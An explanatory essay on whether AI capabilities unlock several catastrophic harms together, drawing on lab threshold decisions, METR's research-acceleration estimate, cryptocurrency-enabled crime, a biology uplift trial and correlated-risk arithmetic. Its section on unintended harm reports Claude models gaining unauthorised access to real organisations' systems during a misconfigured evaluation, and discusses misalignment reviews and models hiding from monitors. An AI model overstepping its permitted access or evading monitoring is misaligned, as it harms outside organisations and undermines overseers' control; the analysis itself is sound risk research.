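|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Biology | Added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Biology | Treated ChatGPT agent as High, the lower of its two thresholds, as a precaution |
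| February 2026 | OpenAI | Cyberattack | Released the first model it treated as High |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Biology | Kept strong safeguards against known weapons for Mythos Preview and judged the threshold for new weapons not reached |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | AI research | Judged the threshold not reached, with less confidence than for any earlier model |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Cyberattack | Withheld Mythos Preview from general release, although its safety policy did not require this |
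| September 2026 | OpenAI | Cyberattack | Declared GPT-6 Astra Critical, the upper threshold |
| November 2026 | METR, reviewing Anthropic | AI research | Found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early warning threshold |

Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at the Critical level. In cybersecurity, a model meets that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general goal. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks from them.

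OpenAI's models reached the High level in biology about seven months before they reached it in cyberattack. They reached Critical in cyberattack only about seven months after that, when they had not yet reached it in biology. Taken at face value, the dates suggest that cyberattack capability started behind biology and later overtook it, rather than that one skill unlocked both.

The dates are imperfect evidence, partly because the thresholds require different levels of ability. The High threshold for biology is about a model helping people with basic training, whereas the Critical threshold for cyberattack is about a model working without people. Even if two abilities stayed equal and rose by 20 points a year, a model would cross a threshold at 60 points nine months before one at 75.

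Caution also affects the timing. Both biology decisions in 2025 were made because danger could not be ruled out, so inconclusive tests could lead a company to the same decision. The wording of the thresholds is also open to interpretation. Anthropic admits that, read very literally, its threshold for new weapons would already cover Mythos Preview and many other models, because they make a skilled team more productive. Anthropic instead asks whether a model offers something like constant access to a world-leading expert.

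Companies can also declare that a threshold has been reached only when they have a model to assess. Anthropic was using Mythos Preview internally by 24 February, six weeks before announcing it. The timing of releases can make two abilities seem to have emerged closer together or further apart than they did. For example, two abilities that developed months apart can appear on the same date if one release contains both.

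By September 2026, Anthropic was handling biology and cybersecurity more similarly than before. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the generally available model has extra safeguards against certain risky tasks in both fields. This shows that one model can need protection in both fields at once, but it doesn't show that the model's abilities in them arrived together.

### Faster AI research as a common cause

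AI research differs from the other fields because progress in it can speed up progress in all of them. Dangerous capabilities could therefore rise together even if the tasks don't depend on the same missing skill.

Anthropic thought that AI had not sped up AI development on a large scale by April 2026. Its staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but progress also depends on computing power for experiments. Anthropic calculated that the pace of progress had less than doubled, and that doubling it would require a productivity gain about ten times as large. It attributed the jump in Mythos Preview's abilities to advances by human researchers.

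In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The staff survey was too small, among other problems, and the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it.

METR then spent 11 weeks examining the question, using Anthropic's internal data and about 15 interviews with its staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main result, that Anthropic's general index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

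METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Applying the same share to the interval for the total acceleration gives a range of 1.4 to 2.4. That range includes a doubling of the pace of progress, which Anthropic said in April was one way a model could reach its AI research threshold.

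Outsiders can check little of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. The same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low.

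If faster research doubled the speed of progress in every field, two fields that would have become dangerous nine months apart would do so four and a half months apart. But METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks with clear answers. Progress in cyberattack could accelerate more easily than progress in biology, where researchers still have to wait for experiments, so the gap between those two fields might grow.

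## Did earlier technologies unlock several kinds of harm at once?

Dangerous AI capabilities have existed for only a few years, so we have to look at older technologies to see how one advance enables several kinds of harm over a longer period. Cryptocurrency is the clearest example. It gave drug dealers, extortionists and a sanctioned state a way to move money without a bank, though they took it up over about eight years. Electric power had far more uses, but it took decades to transform factories and armed forces.

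### General-purpose technologies

Economists call inventions such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the computer chip general-purpose technologies. *General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) defines them as technologies that many industries use, that keep improving for a long time, and that make their users' own inventions more productive. Improvements by users in turn make the technology more valuable.

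The third feature is why general-purpose technologies often disappoint at first. Their users usually have to make further changes before they get the full benefit. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved a little energy, but the large gains came when manufacturers redesigned their factories around electric power.

A shared unlock happens when users have already built everything except one missing capability. A technology can therefore be useful almost everywhere without quickly unlocking anything. One with a narrow function, such as making payments, can unlock several harms if that function was the only part missing from each.

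### What ransomware lacked

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The first known example, the AIDS Trojan of 1989, arrived by post on floppy disks. After the computer had started 90 times, the program hid its folders, encrypted the names of its files and told the owner to send $189 to a post-office box in Panama. Payment by post was slow, and the police could use the address to find the recipient. Mailing disks was also expensive, and because the program encrypted only the names of files, not their contents, experts soon found a way to undo the damage.

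By 2005 extortionists had solved the other two problems. A program called GPCode spread online, encrypted the files themselves and asked for $100 to $200 through an internet payment service. Later groups used prepaid vouchers such as MoneyPak and Paysafecard. *Tracking Ransomware End-to-end*, by Huang, Aliapoulios and colleagues, describes two drawbacks of these vouchers for extortionists. Each was sold only in certain countries, which limited the number of victims who could pay, and local law could force the companies that issued them to reverse a payment or help trace the recipient.

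Bitcoin, which appeared in January 2009, has no such company. A network of computers records every payment in a public ledger, under strings of characters instead of names. Nobody can reverse a payment once the network has accepted it. Anyone can follow the money between strings, but linking a string to a person takes other evidence, such as the records of an exchange where someone sold bitcoins for ordinary money.

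CryptoLocker appeared in September 2013 and was one of the first large ransomware campaigns to use Bitcoin. Victims could also pay with MoneyPak vouchers, so Bitcoin was at first an improvement on a payment method that still worked. *On the Economic Significance of Ransomware Campaigns* (2018) identified 804 Bitcoin ransoms paid to CryptoLocker, worth $449,275, or about $559 each. The study counted only payments whose size and date matched the ransom demands. All payments into the same group of Bitcoin addresses totaled $42.3 million, so the estimate of CryptoLocker's income depends heavily on this filter.

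### Growth in ransom payments

The public ledger lets researchers estimate ransom income, which they could seldom do when criminals used other payment methods. *Ransomware Payments in the Bitcoin Ecosystem* (Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Dupont, 2018) traced payments to 35 kinds of ransomware. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) gives official figures, drawn from reports that financial institutions send to the US Treasury. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* gives an estimate for 2025 by Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency analysis company.

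| Source | Period | Ransom payments |
|---|---|---|
| Paquet-Clouston and colleagues | 2013 to mid-2017 | At least $12.8 million |
| Huang and colleagues | Two years ending in 2017 | At least $16 million |
| FinCEN | 2023 | About $1.1 billion |
| FinCEN | 2024 | About $734 million |
| Chainalysis | 2025 | About $820 million, likely to rise to $900 million |

These figures aren't strictly comparable. The first two are minimums, while FinCEN's include attempted payments. FinCEN also gives two different totals for 2013 to 2021, $2.4 billion and $1.56 billion. Even so, payments in 2023 were more than 100 times the yearly rate that Huang and colleagues found, and differences in counting alone can't easily explain a gap that large.

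Bitcoin was available throughout this period, and it still accounted for 97% of the payments reported to FinCEN between 2022 and 2024. It made the growth in payments possible, but something else must have changed for them to rise so far. One change was that attackers chose wealthier victims. The average CryptoLocker ransom was a sum that a household might pay, whereas FinCEN's median payment in 2024 was $155,257. (Chainalysis puts that year's median at $12,738, probably because it sees more small payments.) Ransomware groups also began buying access to company networks from specialist intruders. Once collecting payment was no longer the main obstacle, the number of wealthy victims they could reach seems to have limited their income.

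Victims have since become less willing to pay. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports that the share who paid fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 28.8% in 2025. Chainalysis credits better responses to attacks and pressure from regulators, among other causes. Attacks claimed by gangs still rose by 50% in 2025. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) counted 2,122 victims named on the gangs' websites in the first three months of 2026, the second-highest first-quarter total on record. Defenders have therefore limited what criminals earn from ransomware without removing the payment method or reducing the number of attacks.

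### Drug markets and a sanctioned state

Online drug markets adopted Bitcoin before ransomware operators did. *The Economic Functioning of Online Drugs Markets* (Bhaskar, Linacre and Machin, 2017) describes two earlier sites that did little to hide their users and took payment through services such as PayPal. Silk Road, which opened in early 2011, combined Bitcoin with Tor, a network that conceals who is visiting a website and where the site is. Its drug listings rose from 343 in May 2011 to about 13,000 in October 2013, when the FBI shut it down.

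Christin (2012), in *Traveling the Silk Road*, used buyers' reviews to estimate Silk Road's sales at about $1.2 million a month in the first half of 2012. By early 2013, sales had reached about $100 million a year, according to Reason's *After Silk Road, Online Illicit Marketplaces for Drugs and Weapons Grow*. Vice's *The Biggest Dark Web Markets Rake in Up to $500,000 a Day* reports that after Silk Road was shut down, its successors together sold $300,000 to $500,000 worth of goods a day before another police operation in November 2014.

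Silk Road needed more than Bitcoin. Buyers had to trust strangers who were breaking the law, so the site held each payment until the goods arrived and published ratings of sellers. It also relied on the ordinary post to deliver drugs. Because Silk Road adopted Tor, Bitcoin and this system of trust at the same time, we can't tell from its success how much each contributed.

Not all of these sales added harm. Soska and Christin (2015) conclude in *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem* that the sites mainly competed with street dealers. Bhaskar and colleagues found that adulterated and low-quality drugs were less of a problem online than on the street, and selling by post removes the risk of violence between buyer and seller. Drug markets are therefore better evidence that Bitcoin opened a new route for crime than that it increased the total harm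 from drugs.

Banks refuse to do business with states under sanctions, as they do with drug dealers. North Korea's large cryptocurrency thefts began around 2017, and in 2025 the country was responsible for about 59% of the more than $3.4 billion stolen, as Garcia (2025) reports in *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again*. Cryptocurrency gave North Korea both something valuable to steal and a way to move the proceeds without a bank.

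Services that launder cryptocurrency are another shared input, and police can target them. Stolen cryptocurrency is of limited use until someone converts it. Huang and colleagues found that many ransomware groups cashed out through a single Russian exchange, BTC-e, which US authorities later seized. Professional launderers now handle much of this conversion. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) puts cryptocurrency laundering at more than $82 billion in 2025, including $16.1 billion handled by Chinese-language networks.

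Not all cryptocurrencies have the properties that made Bitcoin useful to criminals. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) notes that the company behind Tether, a digital currency tied to the dollar, has frozen funds linked to scams and sanctions evasion. Ransomware groups and drug markets still mostly use Bitcoin, which has no company behind it that could freeze funds.

Cryptocurrency most clearly meets the first of the three conditions for a shared unlock, because all these crimes need a way to receive or move money. The second condition was met at different times for different crimes. Drug sellers had almost everything else ready by 2011, while ransomware groups took years longer to learn how to extort large companies. The third was only partly met, since criminals had already used vouchers and PayPal for the same crimes on a smaller scale.

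### Dynamite and the motor car

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867. Gunpowder was too weak to do great damage in small amounts, and nitroglycerine was powerful but liable to explode in transit. Dynamite was powerful and fairly safe to carry, and its use in mining and construction made it easy to obtain. In 1875 a swindler tried to sink a ship with a dynamite time bomb for the insurance money, but the bomb went off early on the quay at Bremerhaven and killed about 80 people. Russian revolutionaries used dynamite against the tsar's Winter Palace in 1880, and Irish republicans bombed British cities with it over the next five years. Safe-breakers and parties to violent labour disputes used it too. But a gunpowder bomb had already killed 12 people at Clerkenwell in London in 1867, so dynamite made an existing kind of attack easier. Dynamite alone was also not enough for the political campaigns,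 which needed organised groups willing to kill.

The car helped robbers outrun local police. In December 1911 the Bonnot gang robbed a bank messenger in Paris and were among the first robbers to escape in a stolen car. In the United States, cheap cars and better roads later helped bank robbers, kidnappers and alcohol smugglers. Part of their advantage was legal, because a police force's authority usually ended at a county or state line. Congress made it a federal crime to take a stolen car across a state line in 1919. In 1934 it made robbery a federal crime at many banks, and also made it one to cross a state line to escape prosecution for serious crimes. These laws reduced the criminals' legal advantage without making cars harder to get.

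### Why electric power took so long

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe a much slower pattern in the spread of electric power. Industrial generators existed by the 1870s, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. The share was just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturing productivity (output relative to labour and capital) grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year in the 1920s.

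The delay was largely rational. Factories built for steam or water power still worked, so replacing them didn't pay. Many owners used electric motors to turn the old shafts and belts that drove groups of machines. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which allowed single-storey factories laid out in the order of the work. Cheaper electricity from regional power companies helped, as did higher wages after mass immigration from Europe ended. David and Wright therefore reject a purely technological explanation.

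In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) found similar delays in armed forces. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had radio by 1900, but its network was still patchy in 1914. Germany did not fully equip its air force with radio until 1938. The US Navy could have used radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it, partly because senior officers feared losing authority aboard their own ships. By contrast, the first modern submarine entered service in 1900, and all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets by 1913.

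Ding and Dafoe attribute the difference to breadth, since a submarine has few uses while electricity requires new skills and organisation across a whole military. But the comparison is imperfect because submarines relied on electric batteries. The first electrically driven submarines also date from the mid-1880s, and counting from then would double the submarine's delay.

Ding and Dafoe want to know when electricity changed the strength of a whole military, so they don't count buying one generator as adopting it. By that standard, a broad technology will almost always seem slow to take effect. Individual uses came much sooner. The Russians jammed Japanese radio signals in combat in 1904, only four years after the British fleet acquired radio, even though Russia lacked the industry to exploit electricity fully.

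### What separates fast cases from slow ones

The difference between a first use and general adoption explains much of the contrast. A factory owner gains from electricity only if it improves average output over years, while a bomber or extortionist can do serious harm by succeeding once. The table shows the time between each technology's appearance and an early notable use.

| Technology and use | Appeared | Early notable use | Delay |
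|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin in online drug sales | 2009 | 2011 | 2 years |
| Bitcoin in ransomware | 2009 | 2013 | 4 years |
| Dynamite in crime | 1867 | 1875 | 8 years |
| Motor car in robbery | 1886 | 1911 | 25 years |

Bitcoin probably spread fastest because it was software that people could download over the existing internet, while cars needed factories, fuel and roads. Bitcoin could also replace PayPal or a voucher while the rest of the crime stayed much the same, whereas electric power benefited factories only after their owners had rebuilt them. And a small criminal group can change its methods without having to persuade admirals or scrap old machinery. The argument that AI will spread slowly is based on the experience of large organisations, so it applies less well to such groups.

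Great harm can take years to follow, even when first use comes quickly. Ransom payments reached their recorded peak ten years after CryptoLocker, which gave police, insurers and companies time to respond, although they used much of it poorly.

These cases can show that a shared unlock is possible, but not how often one happens. Cryptocurrency, dynamite and the car come to mind because crime followed them. The rate would be 30% if they were three of ten technologies that removed a similar barrier, but only 1% if they were three of 300. There is no agreed list of such technologies. David and Wright worry that even the list of general-purpose technologies, which now runs from the waterwheel to the laser, has grown too long to be useful.

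Hindsight also makes it easy to identify which missing technology had been holding a harm back. In the late 19th century, many writers expected electricity to produce death rays, but at first it changed warfare mainly by improving communication. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who pioneered military uses of electricity, wrote in 1904 that radio had no military value. A fairer test would be to choose a set of new technologies before looking at their effects, predict which harms each should unlock and by when, and then count the failed predictions as well as the successful ones.

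## Are general skills what prevents catastrophic misuse?

A new general skill can unlock a catastrophe only if the lack of that skill was preventing it. Sceptics argue that other things usually prevent catastrophes: few people want mass deaths, weapons require materials and hands-on experience, serious attackers already employ skilled people, and defenders adapt. This argument is strong for biological weapons but much weaker for cyberattacks and fraud. It doesn't address most of the danger from an AI system that causes harm without anyone wanting it to.

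### How many people want mass harm?

Most people who have the training to kill on a large scale never try. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues similarly in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that if mass destruction were easy and many people wanted it, we would see far more terrorist attacks than we do. On this view, if AI gives everyone a skill, almost no one will abuse it.

Suppose one person in ten million would kill on a mass scale given the chance. In a world of 8 billion people, that is 800 people. If one person in 100,000 has the necessary skill, and skill is unrelated to intent, we would expect 0.008 people to have both, so probably nobody would. If AI gave the skill to one person in 100, we would expect eight. These numbers are invented, because nobody knows how common such intent is. Rare intent makes the danger smaller, but the danger still grows in proportion to the number of people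 with the skill.

Skill and intent are probably related, though. Becoming a virologist takes years of work among colleagues, and people who want mass deaths may be less likely to finish the training. AI could weaken this protection, since someone who gets the skill from a model can skip the training. The protection also fails occasionally without AI. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, although he died before any trial.

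Records of AI misuse contain little clear evidence of people seeking mass harm. In September 2026 Anthropic described the most notable misuse it had found since the previous December. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported*, reports that one person had asked Claude to help write a grant application for research that would make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more harmful. Anthropic could not determine whether the biological research it had blocked was legitimate, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026). Someone planning a secret attack would probably not apply for a grant, though a state programme might fund work that way.

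Intent is much more common in other domains. Fraudsters and ransomware gangs want money, and states want secrets. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judges that AI is highly likely to make hostile actors faster, more efficient and able to operate on a larger scale, but unlikely to fundamentally change their goals. The intent argument therefore offers little reassurance about crimes that many people already want to commit.

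### Why well-funded weapons programmes failed

Even people who wanted biological weapons have often failed to make good ones. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compares several state and terrorist programmes and argues that materials and written instructions were rarely enough. The work also depended on tacit knowledge, and on managers who kept experienced teams together and let them share what they learned. Secrecy made this harder by separating people who needed to talk to one another.

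When the Soviet Union moved production of an anthrax weapon to a new plant in Kazakhstan, the plant had the written instructions but still needed experienced staff and several years of work. The Soviet programme eventually succeeded, with tens of thousands of employees. Iraq had produced only crude liquid agents by the 1991 Gulf War.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known case outside government. It had intent, a great deal of money, its own buildings and members with scientific training. From 1990 it tried several times to attack people with biological agents, but nobody is known to have died. Later genetic tests showed that the anthrax it released in Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain. Its chemists did make the nerve agent sarin, which killed about 20 people in attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. But the plant the cult built to make sarin by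 the tonne never worked as planned.

Sceptics can fairly conclude from Aum that motive, money and some training were not enough for a biological attack. But some of the cult's problems were with knowledge and checking its work, where AI might help. A good adviser might have told the cult that its anthrax was harmless, or helped it find out. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also partly blames poor coordination and record-keeping, which an AI agent that can manage a long project might reduce. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed former members for a 2011 study, compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most attempts are harmless but one may not be.

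### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether AI can make up for a lack of laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use the internet without AI.

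The trial ran from June to August 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructor or written protocol, and they had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The models' safety filters were off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together they imitate the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was success at all three middle tasks.

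| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

The first ratio has a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but almost everyone failed. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

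The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The difference in success rates for that task was statistically significant among the 128 participants who attended regularly, but just missed significance among all 153. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one.

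The participants' conversations help explain why the benefit was small. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in the DNA task they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show the hand movements. Two in five members of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

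The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they worked on separate tasks instead of one continuous project. But they couldn't study at home or ask an expert, and they had only eight weeks.

The models are now out of date, and people used them as advisers. An agent that retrieves sequences, checks a design and corrects it could remove some errors in the DNA task, because that part of the work happens on a computer. It would help much less with keeping cells free of contamination. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced models.

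Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October 2026 that the company had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his statement in full. The remark gives no figures, so we can't compare it with the trial, but it is a reason not to assume that the 2025 result still holds.

### Attackers who already employ skilled people

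States have intelligence agencies, and ransomware gangs buy access to company networks from specialist intruders. If the most dangerous attackers can already find people to plan long operations, fix mistakes and obtain servers, a model with those skills doesn't remove a constraint for them, so the third condition for a shared unlock isn't met.

However, skilled people are expensive and scarce even for a state. The Chinese group behind the 2025 espionage campaign could presumably have assigned staff to the work it gave Claude, but it probably used Claude because this let a few operators attack many organisations. Recruits can also talk to the police or refuse an order, so a conspiracy becomes riskier as it grows. Replacing some recruits with software would reduce that risk, although the software's developer might be monitoring its use.

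The cost of labour also affects which victims are worth attacking. Suppose an intrusion costs a gang $20,000 in skilled work and one attempt in ten ends in a payment. The gang then needs an average ransom of $200,000 to break even. If AI cuts the cost to $2,000, the gang can break even on ransoms of $20,000, which many more organisations could pay. The lower cost also lets in attackers who could never have raised $20,000. The NCSC considers it highly likely that AI will increase the efficiency and scale of ransomware, the exploitation of software flaws and the manipulation of people, according to Telecompaper's *NCSC highlights growing threat of AI-enabled cyber attacks*. Anthropic goes further, stating in its September account of misuse that elaborate cyberattacks no longer require sophisticated skills.

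A sceptic could accept all this and still reply that more extortion is not a catastrophe. The extra attackers are less capable, and the arithmetic covers only the cost of intrusion. Gangs still have to persuade victims to pay, and then they have to launder the money. The argument about skilled staff is therefore more useful for explaining why AI may not transform the most sophisticated attacks than for predicting the number of attacks.

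### Can defenders keep up?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that society will have time to adapt. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products that use them, and adopting those products. Most effects on society come with adoption, which is limited by how fast people and organisations change their habits, rules and equipment. Electric power spread slowly for similar reasons.

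Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that making models refuse harmful requests can be the main defence. A model asked to write a persuasive email usually can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. They would put more effort into protections at the point of attack, such as email filters, and into using AI to find software flaws before criminals do. If they are right, a general skill could spread to attackers without a matching rise in harm.

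The figures for software flaws in 2026 seem to support them. By mid-November, public records listed more than 100,000 new flaws, more than twice the total for 2025. According to the technology site Clubic, the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI but finds that the share of flaws attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. A successful attack evidently takes more than finding a flaw, and many flaws may be hard to exploit or not worth the effort.

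But if the total doubles and the share stays constant, attackers exploit twice as many flaws. At 1.4%, they exploit about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025. These counts don't measure damage, since criminals may use one flaw against a million computers and another against ten. Attackers may also take months to exploit a flaw, and they may use others that nobody has recorded. The constant share is therefore no evidence that defences have absorbed the increase.

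Two flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, provided a more dramatic test. Security researchers found them during audits that used OpenAI and Google models, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026. Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than website owners could install the fixes. Organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites. According to SC Media UK, five days after the release attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

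The outcome fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument well. Defenders used AI to find the flaws, and site owners reacted within days. But the decoys show that working attacks existed, so the outcome depended on how fast defenders acted. Defenders would not have that head start if an attacker found a flaw first. Five days is also too short to rule out later attacks on sites whose owners never installed the fixes.

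Slow adoption can also hurt defenders. A hospital or water company may take years to replace old equipment, while a small criminal group can adopt a new model in an afternoon. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC warns that years of "tech on the cheap" have left British organisations exposed to AI that finds and exploits longstanding weaknesses. Constantin (2026) reports in *NCSC annual review* that the agency thinks AI-powered malware is likely to hit the country's critical infrastructure by 2028. By December the agency was describing a major step change in AI's offensive capability, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. These forecasts and warnings come from an agency whose job is to get organisations to spend more on security, though it can draw on classified intelligence.

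Developers' defences can fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic found an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for chemical and biological misuse, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company then revised upward its earlier assessment of the risk from known weapons.

### Harm that nobody intends

The scarcity of people who want to cause a catastrophe, and of accomplices willing to help them, protects against human misuse but not against a model that does damage while pursuing a task or a goal of its own. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

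None of the four involved a human attacker. They are weaker evidence that models want to cause harm, because Claude was following instructions to attack targets that the evaluators had described as simulated. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar events, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged, and found no other cases as severe.

A configuration error alone would not cause a catastrophe from a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of such a catastrophe as low in August 2026, up from very low in its previous assessment. Its *Risk Report* (2026) first argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report also makes claims about the models' alignment and the safeguards that would catch harmful actions.

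Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

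The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but did neither. Examples that the company withheld from the public led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If they are right, most of the protection against this hazard comes from models' lack of ability, rather than a lack of willing criminals or materials. That protection could weaken quickly. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own argument that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. The review doesn't identify which abilities are missing, so it doesn't show that they are the six general skills rather than, for example, skill at hiding from monitors. Even a more capable model would be dangerous only if it had harmful goals or badly misunderstood its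 situation.

### The binding constraint in each domain

In biology, what prevents catastrophic misuse depends on the person. A lack of hands-on skill and materials seems to hold novices back. Among professional virologists, the main protection may be that hardly any want to cause mass deaths. General AI skills could matter most to people between these extremes, such as a group like Aum Shinrikyo that has money and some training but can't diagnose its problems. Groups like this are very rare, but a trial with individual novices can't measure how much AI would help such a group.

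Among these hazards, cyberattack has moved furthest from being limited by general AI skills. Until Mythos Preview, models' weak persistence and error repair plausibly limited automated attacks. Attacks on small, weakly defended networks now seem to be limited by how fast defenders fix their systems and how many attackers have access to strong models. States already had the skill to attack important targets, so fear of retaliation probably restrains them more than any lack of skill that AI could make up for.

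Fraudsters are motivated and can hire labour without much difficulty, but they are limited by how well they can win victims' trust, get payments past banks and launder the proceeds. If AI agents multiply the attempts, total losses will depend on whether banks and victims get better at recognising fraud.

Limited capability is the best-supported constraint on loss of control. A model running inside its developer's network would have no trouble obtaining computing power, so if it became capable enough, the remaining protections would be its goals and the people and software monitoring it.

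## How should risks that share a cause be added up?

Good estimates of the yearly chance of catastrophe in each field are not enough to calculate the total risk, which also depends on whether the catastrophes tend to happen together. If each hazard's own probability stays the same, a shared cause makes it more likely that several catastrophes happen in the same year, and also more likely that none do. Most AI risk models treat their inputs as independent, which avoids the problem.

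### Four hazards with and without a shared skill

Suppose, for illustration, that four hazards each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If they are independent, the chance that none causes one is 0.95^4, or 81.5%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 18.5%.

Now suppose there is a 25% chance that AI systems gain a general skill that all four hazards need. With the skill, each hazard has a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, and without it, 1%. Each hazard's overall chance is still 5%, because 0.25 × 17% + 0.75 × 1% = 5%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 52.5% with the skill and 3.9% without it, for a weighted average of 16.1%.

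| Outcome in one year | Independent hazards | Hazards with a shared skill |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 81.5% | 83.9% |
| Exactly one | 17.1% | 12.6% |
| Two or more | 1.4% | 3.5% |
| All four | 0.0006% | 0.02% |

The average number of catastrophes is 0.2 a year whether or not the hazards depend on a shared skill. Sharing a skill makes catastrophes more likely to happen in the same year, so fewer years have any, but four in one year becomes about 33 times as likely.

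The arrival of a shared skill would still increase the danger, raising the probability of each hazard from 1% to 17%. The comparison doesn't show this increase because it holds each probability at 5% overall. Someone who assumed the hazards were independent would be right about each one on average but would badly underestimate the worst years.

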